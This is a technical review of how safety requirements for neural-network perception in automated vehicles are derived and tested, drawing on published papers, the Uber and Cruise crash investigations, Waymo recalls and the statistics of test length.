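To derive an error rate per frame from this, they assume that errors tend to persist. The probability of an error grows by 5% with each frame, and the product of all 143 probabilities must stay below 6×10⁻¹⁰. A starting value of 0.027 satisfies this condition, which gives a minimum accuracy of 0.973. Reproducing this figure requires letting the probabilities exceed 1 from the 76th frame onwards and reach almost 28 by the last frame.

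If the probabilities are capped at 1, the same condition allows a starting value of about 0.24, or an accuracy of 0.76. The 5% growth rate also has no stated source, and a 10% rate would raise the corrected model's required accuracy to about 0.86. The model is a reasonable attempt to account for persistent errors, but its result depends on a growth rate that nobody has measured.

Shahbeigi and colleagues lower their accuracy requirement from 0.973 to 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors, to account for other safeguards in the car and the results of offline validation. They do not say how much either contributes, so 0.889 is a number they chose after the calculations. It happens to be stricter than the corrected model requires.

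The limit for frames in which the network reports no lane marking rests on a different assumption. It is 0.798, the 94th root of 6×10⁻¹⁰, which assumes that the 94 frames are independent. The network could then report nothing in about four frames in five and still meet the limit, which is far too generous if a worn stretch of road or low sun hides the markings for a whole second. Applying the growth model to these 94 frames in the same way would have given a limit of about 0.08.

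The published limits are an error rate of at most 0.027 and no detection in at most 0.798 of frames. A network can meet both limits with a recall as low as 0.88 or a precision as low as 0.87, so the required recall of 0.910 and precision of 0.995 must depend on further assumptions. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee that the network stays within the error limit either. If every frame shows a lane marking, a network with a recall of 0.910 misses the marking in 9% of frames, more than three times the permitted 2.7%.

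The last requirement is that the mean squared error of the detected positions be below "0.66 m". Mean squared error is measured in square metres, though, and 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the 0.66 metres allowed for the car's position.

Shahbeigi and colleagues' paper is short and defers the full derivations to later work, which may supply some of the missing steps. It also states that a probability cannot cover failures that recur whenever a particular input appears. Developers must remove these failures, and they must repeat the safety process if validation reveals one that they can reproduce.

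Their paper links every requirement on the network to the requirement above it and to a paragraph of justification. A reader can see where each number belongs in the argument but can recalculate very few of them. The paper's format for writing requirements is probably more useful. Each requirement includes the context, the metric, the acceptable value, the number of successive inputs over which to judge it, the permitted probability of failure and the confidence. If the crossing case had used this format, it would have been clear whether its one-in-five rule applied to every run of five frames.

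### Thresholds from experiments

*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) presents a method for finding test images that reveal a network's weaknesses. The method needs target values derived from the system's safety requirements, but the paper gives none for either of its two cases.

In one case, a network that recognises stop signs missed 3.33% of them in a public dataset. After Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to the images, it missed 32.6%. When a run-time monitor rejected unfamiliar images, the miss rate on the remaining snowy images was 7.9%. The 3.33% miss rate would satisfy Paterson and colleagues' requirement that stop signs be detected in 95% of frames, although the network is unfit for snow.

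In the other case, a network marks which parts of an image are railway track. Sahu and Carlan found that the overlap between the marked areas and the true ones fell from 57.68% to 43.87% in artificial fog. Without a requirement based on a hazard, nobody can tell whether even 57.68% is good enough. Such scores are normally averaged over all the classes a network distinguishes, which here include sky and vegetation, so the network could score poorly because it outlines trees badly, or score well despite missing a section of rail.

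Sahu and Carlan consider trusting a metric and a threshold found by experimenting on a variety of datasets "currently the only choice". This is plausible for some of the measures they use, such as how many combinations of weather and lighting a dataset covers, because no known formula relates these to accidents. It is too pessimistic for miss rates, because engineers can set limits on them by calculation or simulation even if some of the inputs are uncertain.

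### The case for provisional numbers

A team has good reasons to begin with inherited or chosen numbers. Early in a project, nobody knows what a network can achieve or how its errors will be distributed, and the rest of the vehicle may not exist yet. If the team waited for a full derivation, it would be slower to find problems that even a rough number can reveal. Gauerhof and colleagues suggest refining the requirements through exploratory analysis of public datasets. Borg and colleagues built a prototype before they settled SMIRK's requirements, and found that this sped up the later safety work. Shahbeigi and colleagues expect to adjust their 30 cm minimum length for a detected lane marking after testing.

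There is a risk that a team adjusts the number to suit the network. The 0.889 for lane detection partly reflects offline validation results, and if those results were the reason for accepting more errors, the requirement is no longer an independent test of the network. SMIRK's 3% limit on bad sequences raises a similar doubt, because the measured 2.3% meets that limit but exceeds the written limit of 1%. Borg and colleagues may have made a clerical error, but a reader cannot tell. A dated record of each change and the reason for it would remove the doubt.

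Revisions are easier to justify when they depend on what the vehicle does. SMIRK suits this kind of test because its software and test scenarios are public. An engineer could degrade its network until it barely reached 93%, first with scattered misses and then with misses that last a whole encounter, and rerun the 25 scenarios. If the car hit pedestrians it had previously avoided, 93% would be too low for this braking system. If it still avoided them, the engineer could lower the figure further to find where collisions begin.

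## Accidents, recalls and interviews with engineers

A safety case contains only the requirements its engineers thought of. Accident investigations and recalls can reveal some they missed, and interviews with engineers help explain why these requirements are hard to write. In the main cases here, the vehicle had detected the person, bus or flooded lane before things went wrong, so a lower miss rate would not have been enough.

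### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's own data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

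The car's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. The label "other" had no goal, so the software treated objects with that label as standing still. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

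| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
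| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but no prediction placed her in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before the impact. One reason was the lost positions, and another was that Uber had not given the software a goal for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Even while a label stayed the same, the software predicted that she would move along the road, not across it.

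The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. Avoiding the collision would have required braking beyond these limits, so the software suppressed braking for one second to check for a false alarm and let the operator take over. The operator received no alert until that second had passed. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

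The car had detected the woman early enough to stop. Within Uber's limits, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, and it came within that distance of her a little over two seconds before the impact. The radar had detected her more than three seconds before that. By the time the software identified the emergency, braking immediately within the same limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up.

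Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, with its system braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed.

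### Why a detection rate would have missed the fault

Suppose a tester scores this encounter at ten images a second, which gives 56 images. If any detection in the right place counts as correct, recall is close to 100%. If the label must also be "pedestrian", recall is zero. But in a test of 100,000 images, these 56 errors raise the overall miss rate by less than 0.06 percentage points.

Neither score measures how often a detector changes its label. Suppose two detectors each call a pedestrian a vehicle in five of ten images and a bicycle in the other five. The first changes its label once, halfway through, and the second changes it after every image. The two detectors score the same, but the second makes the software discard the pedestrian's earlier positions nine times instead of once.

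The missing requirement was that the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, which needs no numerical threshold. After the crash, Uber made this change, had the software allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and stopped suppressing emergency braking. It then ran the recorded sensor data through the new software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, Uber said that this version classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The software contained other changes, so the rerun can't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

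Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. At 45 mph, the car travels 20 metres in that second. If the software had been able to meet a strict limit on false alarms, Uber would have had no reason for the delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

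Uber's design also relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and found that she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. If a fault tree had used a 1% probability that the operator would be inattentive in an emergency, that figure would have been too low by a factor of 34 for this trip.

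Uber knew that pedestrians crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians, and operators' training covered such encounters. Counting crashes, however, would not have revealed how the software handled pedestrians. In the previous 18 months, Uber's self-driving test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents, but in 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car.

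### Losing a pedestrian for a few frames

Briefly losing detection of an object can also cause a collision, even when the system labels the object correctly. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes such a case in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The researchers generated simulated scenes to find perception failures. In one, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that accounted for them. It then lost the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if the road were clear. When it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid a collision.

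A tracker that kept track of the object during the gap in detections would probably have prevented this. Limiting the average miss rate would not have, so a more useful requirement is a limit on how long an object can be missing from the planner's input. That limit depends on how quickly the planner reacts when the road appears clear.

In another simulated case, Apollo detected a pedestrian late, slowed down in time, and then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting. A longer detection range might have helped, but the software also needed a rule for what to do after slowing down. Because the researchers were searching for failures, these cases don't show how often Apollo would fail in ordinary traffic.

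### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

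The taxi had started tracking the pedestrian 38 seconds before it hit her. When she crossed its lane, the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time, so the taxi kept accelerating and gained 8 mph in 2.6 seconds. California law requires drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Better detection could not have made the taxi slow down, because the detection and prediction were already right.

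The software also predicted, 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, that she and the other car would follow paths consistent with a collision. But it did not account for possible collisions between other road users. The other car struck her about two seconds after that prediction, and the taxi then tracked her only intermittently.

The pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Koopman points out that the taxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed. It sent the braking command 0.53 seconds after she landed, in response to an unidentified object. Cruise describes the impact as unavoidable. Koopman's calculation allows for the delay in the brakes but not for time to confirm a detection. Requiring a detection in three successive images, at ten images a second, would take at least 0.2 seconds. However, the taxi had almost three seconds to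 respond after the first collision, so a requirement to slow down when someone is hit in the next lane would have been more useful than slightly faster detection.

The dragging had a different cause. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over, and the taxi moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. The taxi's body partly hid the woman from its lidar sensors. One camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

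The limits on missed encounters in earlier sections would not have covered this, because the encounter was over before the taxi began to drag her. The taxi needed a separate requirement to stay still after a collision until someone had located the pedestrian. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed a remote operator's permission to move.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives a rare published estimate of how often such a fault could cause harm. Cruise used past driving data and simulation to estimate that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 20 mph, that is between 2×10⁻⁷ and 2×10⁻⁶ per hour. Yu and colleagues' target for all perception failures was 6.8×10⁻⁷ per hour, so this fault alone could produce 30% to 300% of the rate that a similar target allows. Cruise paused its driverless fleet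 and updated the software, which it had installed in 950 vehicles.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety.

In some circumstances, Waymo's cars stopped for a school bus with flashing lights but drove on before the lights were off or the stop arm had folded away, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had responded to the bus, so detecting a larger share of school buses would not have fixed the defect. The system needs a requirement for when a stopped car may set off again. That requirement may also need a limit on how often the perception system wrongly classifies flashing lights as off.

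The second recall concerned flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that it could not safely cross, and slow down without stopping. The defect was again in the car's response to what it detected. As an interim measure, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate (NHTSA, 2026). Li and colleagues similarly excluded some light conditions for their simulated aircraft.

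In June 2026, Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the cars may have failed to recognise the zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first cause calls for a limit on the share of construction zones a car fails to recognise, but the second calls for a rule about priorities, because a car with perfect recognition could still drive into the zone. Until engineers know how many of the events had each cause, they can't tell how much a better detector would help.

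The Washington Times (2026) reported from the recall filing that Waymo's cars entered construction zones near Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and that seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco area on 18 May. Twelve of the 13 events therefore happened on two days, which would be unlikely if the errors were independent. Cars with the same software will probably make the same mistake at the same closure. A test in which 100 cars drove past one closure would therefore give 100 encounters but sample only one closure.

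Problems continued after the recall. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) also mentions a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. A car could detect every patrol car correctly and still lack a rule requiring it to stay behind them. *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports more recalls later that month.

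Investigations and recalls cover only the failures that somebody noticed and considered serious. If another sensor or a cautious planner compensates for a missed detection, usually nobody investigates it. Investigations and recalls can therefore show that a particular requirement was missing, but not whether missing requirements cause more harm than ordinary missed detections. Recall filings are also brief, and manufacturers write the defect descriptions themselves.

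### What engineers say about breaking requirements down

Interviews can show how companies write requirements before anything goes wrong. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies in the Swedish automotive industry. The participants included safety engineers, machine learning engineers, testers and product owners. The researchers grouped the participants' statements by theme and discussed the findings with about 20 people in a workshop.

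About 17 of the 19 interviewees talked about breaking requirements down. One described dividing a limit, such as one collision in a billion hours, among the parts of the system, as in the earlier risk calculations. Another thought this impossible for automated driving because nobody can capture a vehicle's whole behaviour in requirements. That engineer expected to start with rough requirements and refine them through road tests.

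The two approaches are compatible if the team works out what each test result means for the risk target. Several participants found the last steps of the breakdown hardest. One participant could estimate roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely people had to label the training images, because that depends on how the software works. The requirement then passes from team to team, and details get lost.

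Labelling also affects the metrics engineers derive from hazards. One participant said annotators get confused about whether a vehicle is in the car's own lane, for example during a lane change or where the road has double lines. The metric Salay and colleagues derived counts misses of the nearest car ahead, so it depends on this judgement. If annotators assign a merging car to the wrong lane, the metric may not count a dangerous miss.

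Two participants said that clients sometimes ask for a precision or accuracy that nobody could achieve with the data they supply. Another explained that engineers keep requirements on single components achievable by using several sensors and algorithms that are very unlikely to miss the same pedestrian. As with the runway system's three cameras, this works only to the extent that the sensors and algorithms fail independently.

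The participants could not reveal their companies' target values, so outsiders can't compare them with the published ones. The percentages in the study show how many people raised a topic, not how many agreed about it. The researchers recruited participants through open calls and their own contacts, and some of the researchers work for companies in the industry. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) reports findings about data and labelling from the same interviews, so it does not independently confirm the first study.

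### Requirements that fall out of date

A requirement can be right when engineers write it and wrong a year later. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, use "requirements debt" for the build-up of incomplete, inconsistent or outdated requirements. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each. (They count 13 companies, but their list of participants names 11.)

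They describe several ways in which the debt grows:

- Developers retrain a network, and the written requirements no longer describe what it does.
- A new sensor has a different range or resolution, but the team doesn't update every requirement and test that depends on it.
- A new function, such as predicting where pedestrians will go, needs a certain accuracy or reaction time that nobody writes down.

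For example, if the sign detector on taxiing aircraft were given a new camera with 10 metres less range, the derived miss rate would be far too lenient. The Uber crash involved an unwritten dependency, since the path prediction worked properly only if an object's label stayed the same.

The mechanisms are plausible, but the interviews support them less directly than the paper suggests. Several quotations describe changing technology without mentioning an outdated requirement. One participant says new software can make the same hardware behave differently. Saeeda and Abraham take this as evidence of delayed testing, although the participant doesn't say any test was late. The study is a good source of things to check when a system changes, but it can't show how often companies fail to check them.

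Companies also keep their methods private. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) assume that the industry has defined processes for choosing which performance measures a vehicle should monitor while driving, but they know of none that is public. They developed their own in a German research project. In their example, safety engineers want to monitor the probability that the car misses a pedestrian at a crossing. The car can't measure this directly because it has no way to identify the pedestrians it missed, so Schubert and colleagues suggest monitoring substitutes, such as the network's uncertainty, the weather and the time of day. Engineers would then need separate evidence of how well those substitutes predict missed pedestrians.

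## Whether the derived requirements can be tested

Developers can count a detector's misses on labelled recordings before the vehicle goes on sale. Whether such a count can confirm a derived limit depends mainly on how low the limit is.

### Three divided by the target

Suppose a detector misses a fraction p of encounters, independently of one another. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester chooses n so that a detector with a rate of exactly p would pass only 5% of the time:

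n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Requirement | Test without a single failure |
| --- | --- |
| Miss at most 2×10⁻⁴ of No Entry signs | 15,000 encounters |
| Miss at most 5×10⁻⁷ of pedestrians | 6 million encounters |
| Lane centring fails at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour | 300 million hours |

An ordinary test programme could complete only the test for signs, which needs 7,500 flights if an aircraft meets two signs per flight. At 2 pedestrian encounters an hour, 6 million encounters would take 3 million hours of driving. Driving for 300 million hours would take a single car 34,000 years.

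The detector also needs a true miss rate of about 7×10⁻⁶, or 1/28 of the limit, to have a 90% chance of passing a test of 15,000 encounters without a miss.

Testers can allow a few misses if they make the test longer. Allowing one miss raises the required number of encounters from 15,000 to about 24,000, and allowing two raises it to 31,500. Testers have to choose the number of allowed misses in advance because, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, extending a failed test gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. If testers extend the test to 24,000 encounters whenever they see one miss in the first 15,000, a detector with a miss rate exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

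Sequential tests avoid this problem because the tester sets the rules for stopping early or continuing before the test begins. But they rarely reduce the minimum test length. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, a common version reduces it only if the tester accepts about a 92% or higher chance of rejecting a system that is good enough.

The required test distance also depends on the confidence level, which ISO 21448 does not prescribe. Demonstrating the standard's limit of one unintended braking in 2 million kilometres takes 2 million kilometres without a failure at 63% confidence, 6 million at 95% and 9.2 million at 99%.

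### The arguments of 1993 and 2016

Engineers faced this problem with conventional software long before they faced it with neural networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

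Butler and Finelli also examined whether debugging could shorten the testing. They used a reliability growth model, which predicts the reliability of a program's latest version from the failure rates of successive corrected versions. They fitted the model to six programs and calculated how long testers would take to find the last bug they had to remove for each program to meet the target. The times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

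*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging has diminishing returns. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later ones take longer to find and removing them helps less. In one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times once 130 had. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures could rule that out. This is a particular concern with neural networks, because retraining can change the network's output for any image.

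Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour leaves a chance of about 10% that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have at least one such failure in 30 years, which seems a reasonable limit for one of many critical systems. But they argue that nobody can show that complex software meets it. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical class of software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

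In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied classical statistics to automated cars. Their main result, as reported in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), is that a car must cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. This distance is again 3/p, where p is the human fatality rate per mile. Showing that the car's rate is 20% below the human rate takes about 5 billion miles, because some fatalities will occur over that distance.

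Larger fleets have since made part of this feasible. The 3,871 cars in Waymo's June 2026 recall would cover 275 million miles in four months if they drove around the clock at an average of 25 mph. But they can do so only after public deployment, and after every software update it is unclear how much of the earlier mileage still counts. The same fleet would need almost nine years of non-stop driving to reach 300 million hours.

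Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target takes 1.3 years. A pedestrian detector is similar in some ways, because a computer can replay a recorded encounter at any time. Replaying 6 million encounters of 1.2 seconds each takes 83 days on one computer at normal speed. Collecting and labelling 6 million different encounters is harder.

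### Images, encounters and places

Pai calculates how many test images the developers of the sign detector need. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the tolerance, and δ is the highest acceptable probability that the measured and true miss rates differ by more than ε. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between the network's required miss rate of 0.1 and the 0.124 at which the system only just meets its budget. With δ at 10⁻³, the test needs 26,393 independent images. If the network's measured miss rate on them is at most 0.1, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112.

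Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the distribution of the data, so it requires more images than necessary. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, needs only about 7,000. For rare events the difference is much larger. Measuring the share of missed signs to within 10⁻⁴, half the budget, takes 380 million encounters under Hoeffding's inequality, whereas a test without failures needs about 35,000 for the same δ.

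However, successive images of the same sign are not independent. At ten images a second, 26,393 images are only 44 minutes of video, or 2,200 encounters of 12 images each. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per encounter and ρ is the correlation between misses in the same encounter.

| Correlation within an encounter | Equivalent number of independent images |
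| --- | --- |
| 0 | 26,393 |
| 0.1 | 12,600 |
| 0.5 | 4,100 |
| 1 | 2,200 |

More images of the same signs do little to solve this, and even independent images would confirm only the miss rate per image. If the system detected the sign in all 2,200 encounters, testers could conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.14% of signs, an upper bound seven times the budget. Pai gives no sample size for testing the limit per encounter.

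Encounters can also depend on one another, like those of cars that pass the same road closure. Suppose 15,000 encounters come from 1,000 signs that aircraft passed 15 times each. If the network misses signs because they are faded, the test contains only 1,000 independent samples, and a result without misses supports an upper limit of 0.3% on the miss rate. But if the aircraft will only use the airports where these signs stand, the test has covered every sign they will meet, and the repeated passes are useful samples of light and weather. Testers therefore have to decide which causes of error matter before they can count their independent samples.

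### Wrong labels, rare groups and different roads

Labeling errors limit how accurate a test can be. Suppose the people who label the recordings overlook one pedestrian in 1,000. In 15,000 encounters they overlook 15, but a detector with a miss-rate limit of 2×10⁻⁴ may miss only three. If the detector misses the same 15 pedestrians and no others, the test records no misses, although the true miss rate is five times the limit.

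Labelling a shadow or a statue as a pedestrian makes a correct detector appear to miss someone. Checking every apparent miss takes little work, but it corrects only the labelling errors that count against the detector. To find pedestrians that both the labellers and the detector missed, a team needs a second set of labels from people who have not seen the detector's output, or from another sensor. Labelling whole encounters also helps, because a pedestrian who is a few pixels tall at 80 metres is obvious at 20.

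False alarms can be even harder to label. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary. Labellers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the result depends on the model they use. The paper's statistics assume that the labels are correct.

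Each rare group needs its own sample, as does each combination of weather and distance. If wheelchair users make up 1% of encounters, a test of 15,000 encounters includes about 150 of them. If the detector misses none of these, the team can conclude only that it misses fewer than 2% of wheelchair users. To confirm the 2×10⁻⁴ limit for this group, the team needs 15,000 encounters with wheelchair users, or 1.5 million encounters in total if it collects them at random.

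A very small group may not appear in the test. If it makes up one encounter in 10,000, a test of 15,000 encounters has a 22% chance of containing none of its members. A component that missed every member of the group would use only half the budget.

Teams can deliberately look for rare groups, but the test data then no longer follow the operational profile. Suppose a detector misses 0.005% of pedestrians by day and 0.2% at night. If 5% of test encounters take place at night, the average miss rate is 0.015%, which is within a budget of 0.02%. If 20% of real encounters take place at night, the real average is 0.044%. The test average is too low because the test has too small a share of night encounters, even though it measured both miss rates correctly.

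### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

Dong and colleagues propose a way to estimate a classifier's failure probability that includes these weights. Like Pai, they add up errors weighted by how often the inputs occur, but they group the inputs into small cells and estimate an error rate for each cell. The calculation for day and night is this sum with two cells. Dong and colleagues use far more, and base the cell size on the observation that images with different true labels in image datasets are always at least some minimum distance apart. If the cells are smaller than that distance, all inputs in a cell should share one label. They estimate how likely each cell is by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution. To estimate a cell's error rate, they generate random inputs within it and count how many the network misclassifies, so one labelled image can stand for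 many similar ones.

Photographs have too many pixels for anyone to list every cell. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues therefore used another network to compress each image into eight numbers, estimated the distribution of those numbers, and tested a random sample of cells.

The method replaces a large number of tests with two assumptions, that nearby inputs have the same label and that the collected data follow the operational profile. Dong and colleagues concede that the second assumption may fail, because developers usually balance the classes when they collect training data.

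The method also assumes that the network's most common answer is correct in any cell with no labelled data. If the network always gives the same wrong answer in such a cell, the method counts the cell as free of errors. This may help explain why, in a simple example with 62,500 cells, the method estimated a failure probability of 0.49% although the network got 1.8% of the test data wrong. The estimate applies to single inputs, so engineers still have to work out how errors cluster within an encounter.

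### Starting from prior evidence

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine test results with earlier evidence. The usual method starts from a prior, a complete probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test. The choice of prior can change how much testing is needed, even when the assessor claims to know nothing. With a flat prior, the sign detector needs the same 15,000 encounters as before, but with the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, it needs about 9,600. Betschinske and colleagues argue that switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test.

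Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks the assessor for much less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a floor below which the rate cannot be. The method then considers every prior that fits these statements and uses the one least favourable to the claim. If the test has no failures, that prior puts probability θ on a rate of ε and the rest on a rate just above the claimed limit p. After n trials:

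confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human fatality rate, with a goal 100 times stricter than that rate. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality instead of 275 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The next table shows the results of the same formula for the sign detector, again with a goal 100 times stricter than the limit.

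| Prior confidence in a miss rate of at most 2×10⁻⁶ | Encounters without a miss for 95% confidence in 2×10⁻⁴ |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 26,000 |
| 50% | 14,900 |
| 90% | 3,800 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the last row, the assessor was already confident enough before the test and needs no encounters. The method replaces test volume with prior evidence, so its result is only as good as the reasons for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these reasons could come from a simple safety system that backs up the learned components and can be verified by conventional means. A neural network alone offers no comparable evidence. The saving is also modest for the strictest limits. At 90% prior confidence, the lane-centring target still requires about 75 million hours.

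Prior evidence can also carry over from one place to another. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles in one city, and the assessor is 99% confident that it is at least as safe in a second city. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the car needs 170 million miles in the second city. That is more than it needed in the first, because the assessor started with stronger evidence about the first city.

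Salako and Muhammad extend the method to classifiers that can make two kinds of error, false positives and false negatives. Distinguishing between them makes no difference when there are no failures. But if the assessor must allow that a good classifier might never make one kind of error, a single error of that kind reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no further success restores it.

If the assessor can set a lower bound on the rate of each kind of error, recovery is possible but slow. In one example, recovery takes about 10¹³ further classifications, roughly a thousand times more than if the assessor had ignored the kind of error. Recording only that a failure happened therefore gives a more favourable result from less information, so developers should log the kind of error.

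Doubts about whether successive test results are independent have a similar effect. Salako and Muhammad model an assessor with such doubts. As successes accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may mean only that conditions stayed easy. More data of the same kind cannot remove that doubt, so the assessor needs tests in conditions that might cause failures.

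### Testing the parts separately

Engineers can also measure the factors of a risk calculation separately and combine the results, as Betschinske and colleagues discuss in their 2025 review of ways to make validation more efficient. For missed pedestrians, engineers can count encounters in ordinary traffic and measure the miss rate on routes with many pedestrians. At 97.5% confidence for each factor, demonstrating a miss rate below 5×10⁻⁷ requires 7.4 million encounters, somewhat more than before. But on streets with 100 encounters an hour, that takes 74,000 hours of driving, compared with 3.7 million in ordinary traffic. This method assumes that the detector misses the same share of pedestrians on busy streets as elsewhere.

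Betschinske and colleagues describe a proposal for unintended braking that counts false predictions of a collision, most of which never lead to braking. If at most one in 1,000 does, a limit of one unintended braking in 2 million kilometres allows one false prediction every 2,000 kilometres. Driving 7,400 kilometres without a false prediction can confirm this rate. The saving in test distance can disappear if one factor, such as the share of false predictions that lead to braking, is itself hard to measure.

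However, confirming the one-in-1,000 figure takes about 3,700 false predictions, none of which makes the car brake. At one false prediction every 2,000 kilometres, the car would have to drive 7.4 million kilometres to collect them, more than the 6 million needed for the direct test. Recordings from older vehicles could supply them, but engineers would have to show that the older vehicles' false predictions were similar to the car's, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to adjust for differences.

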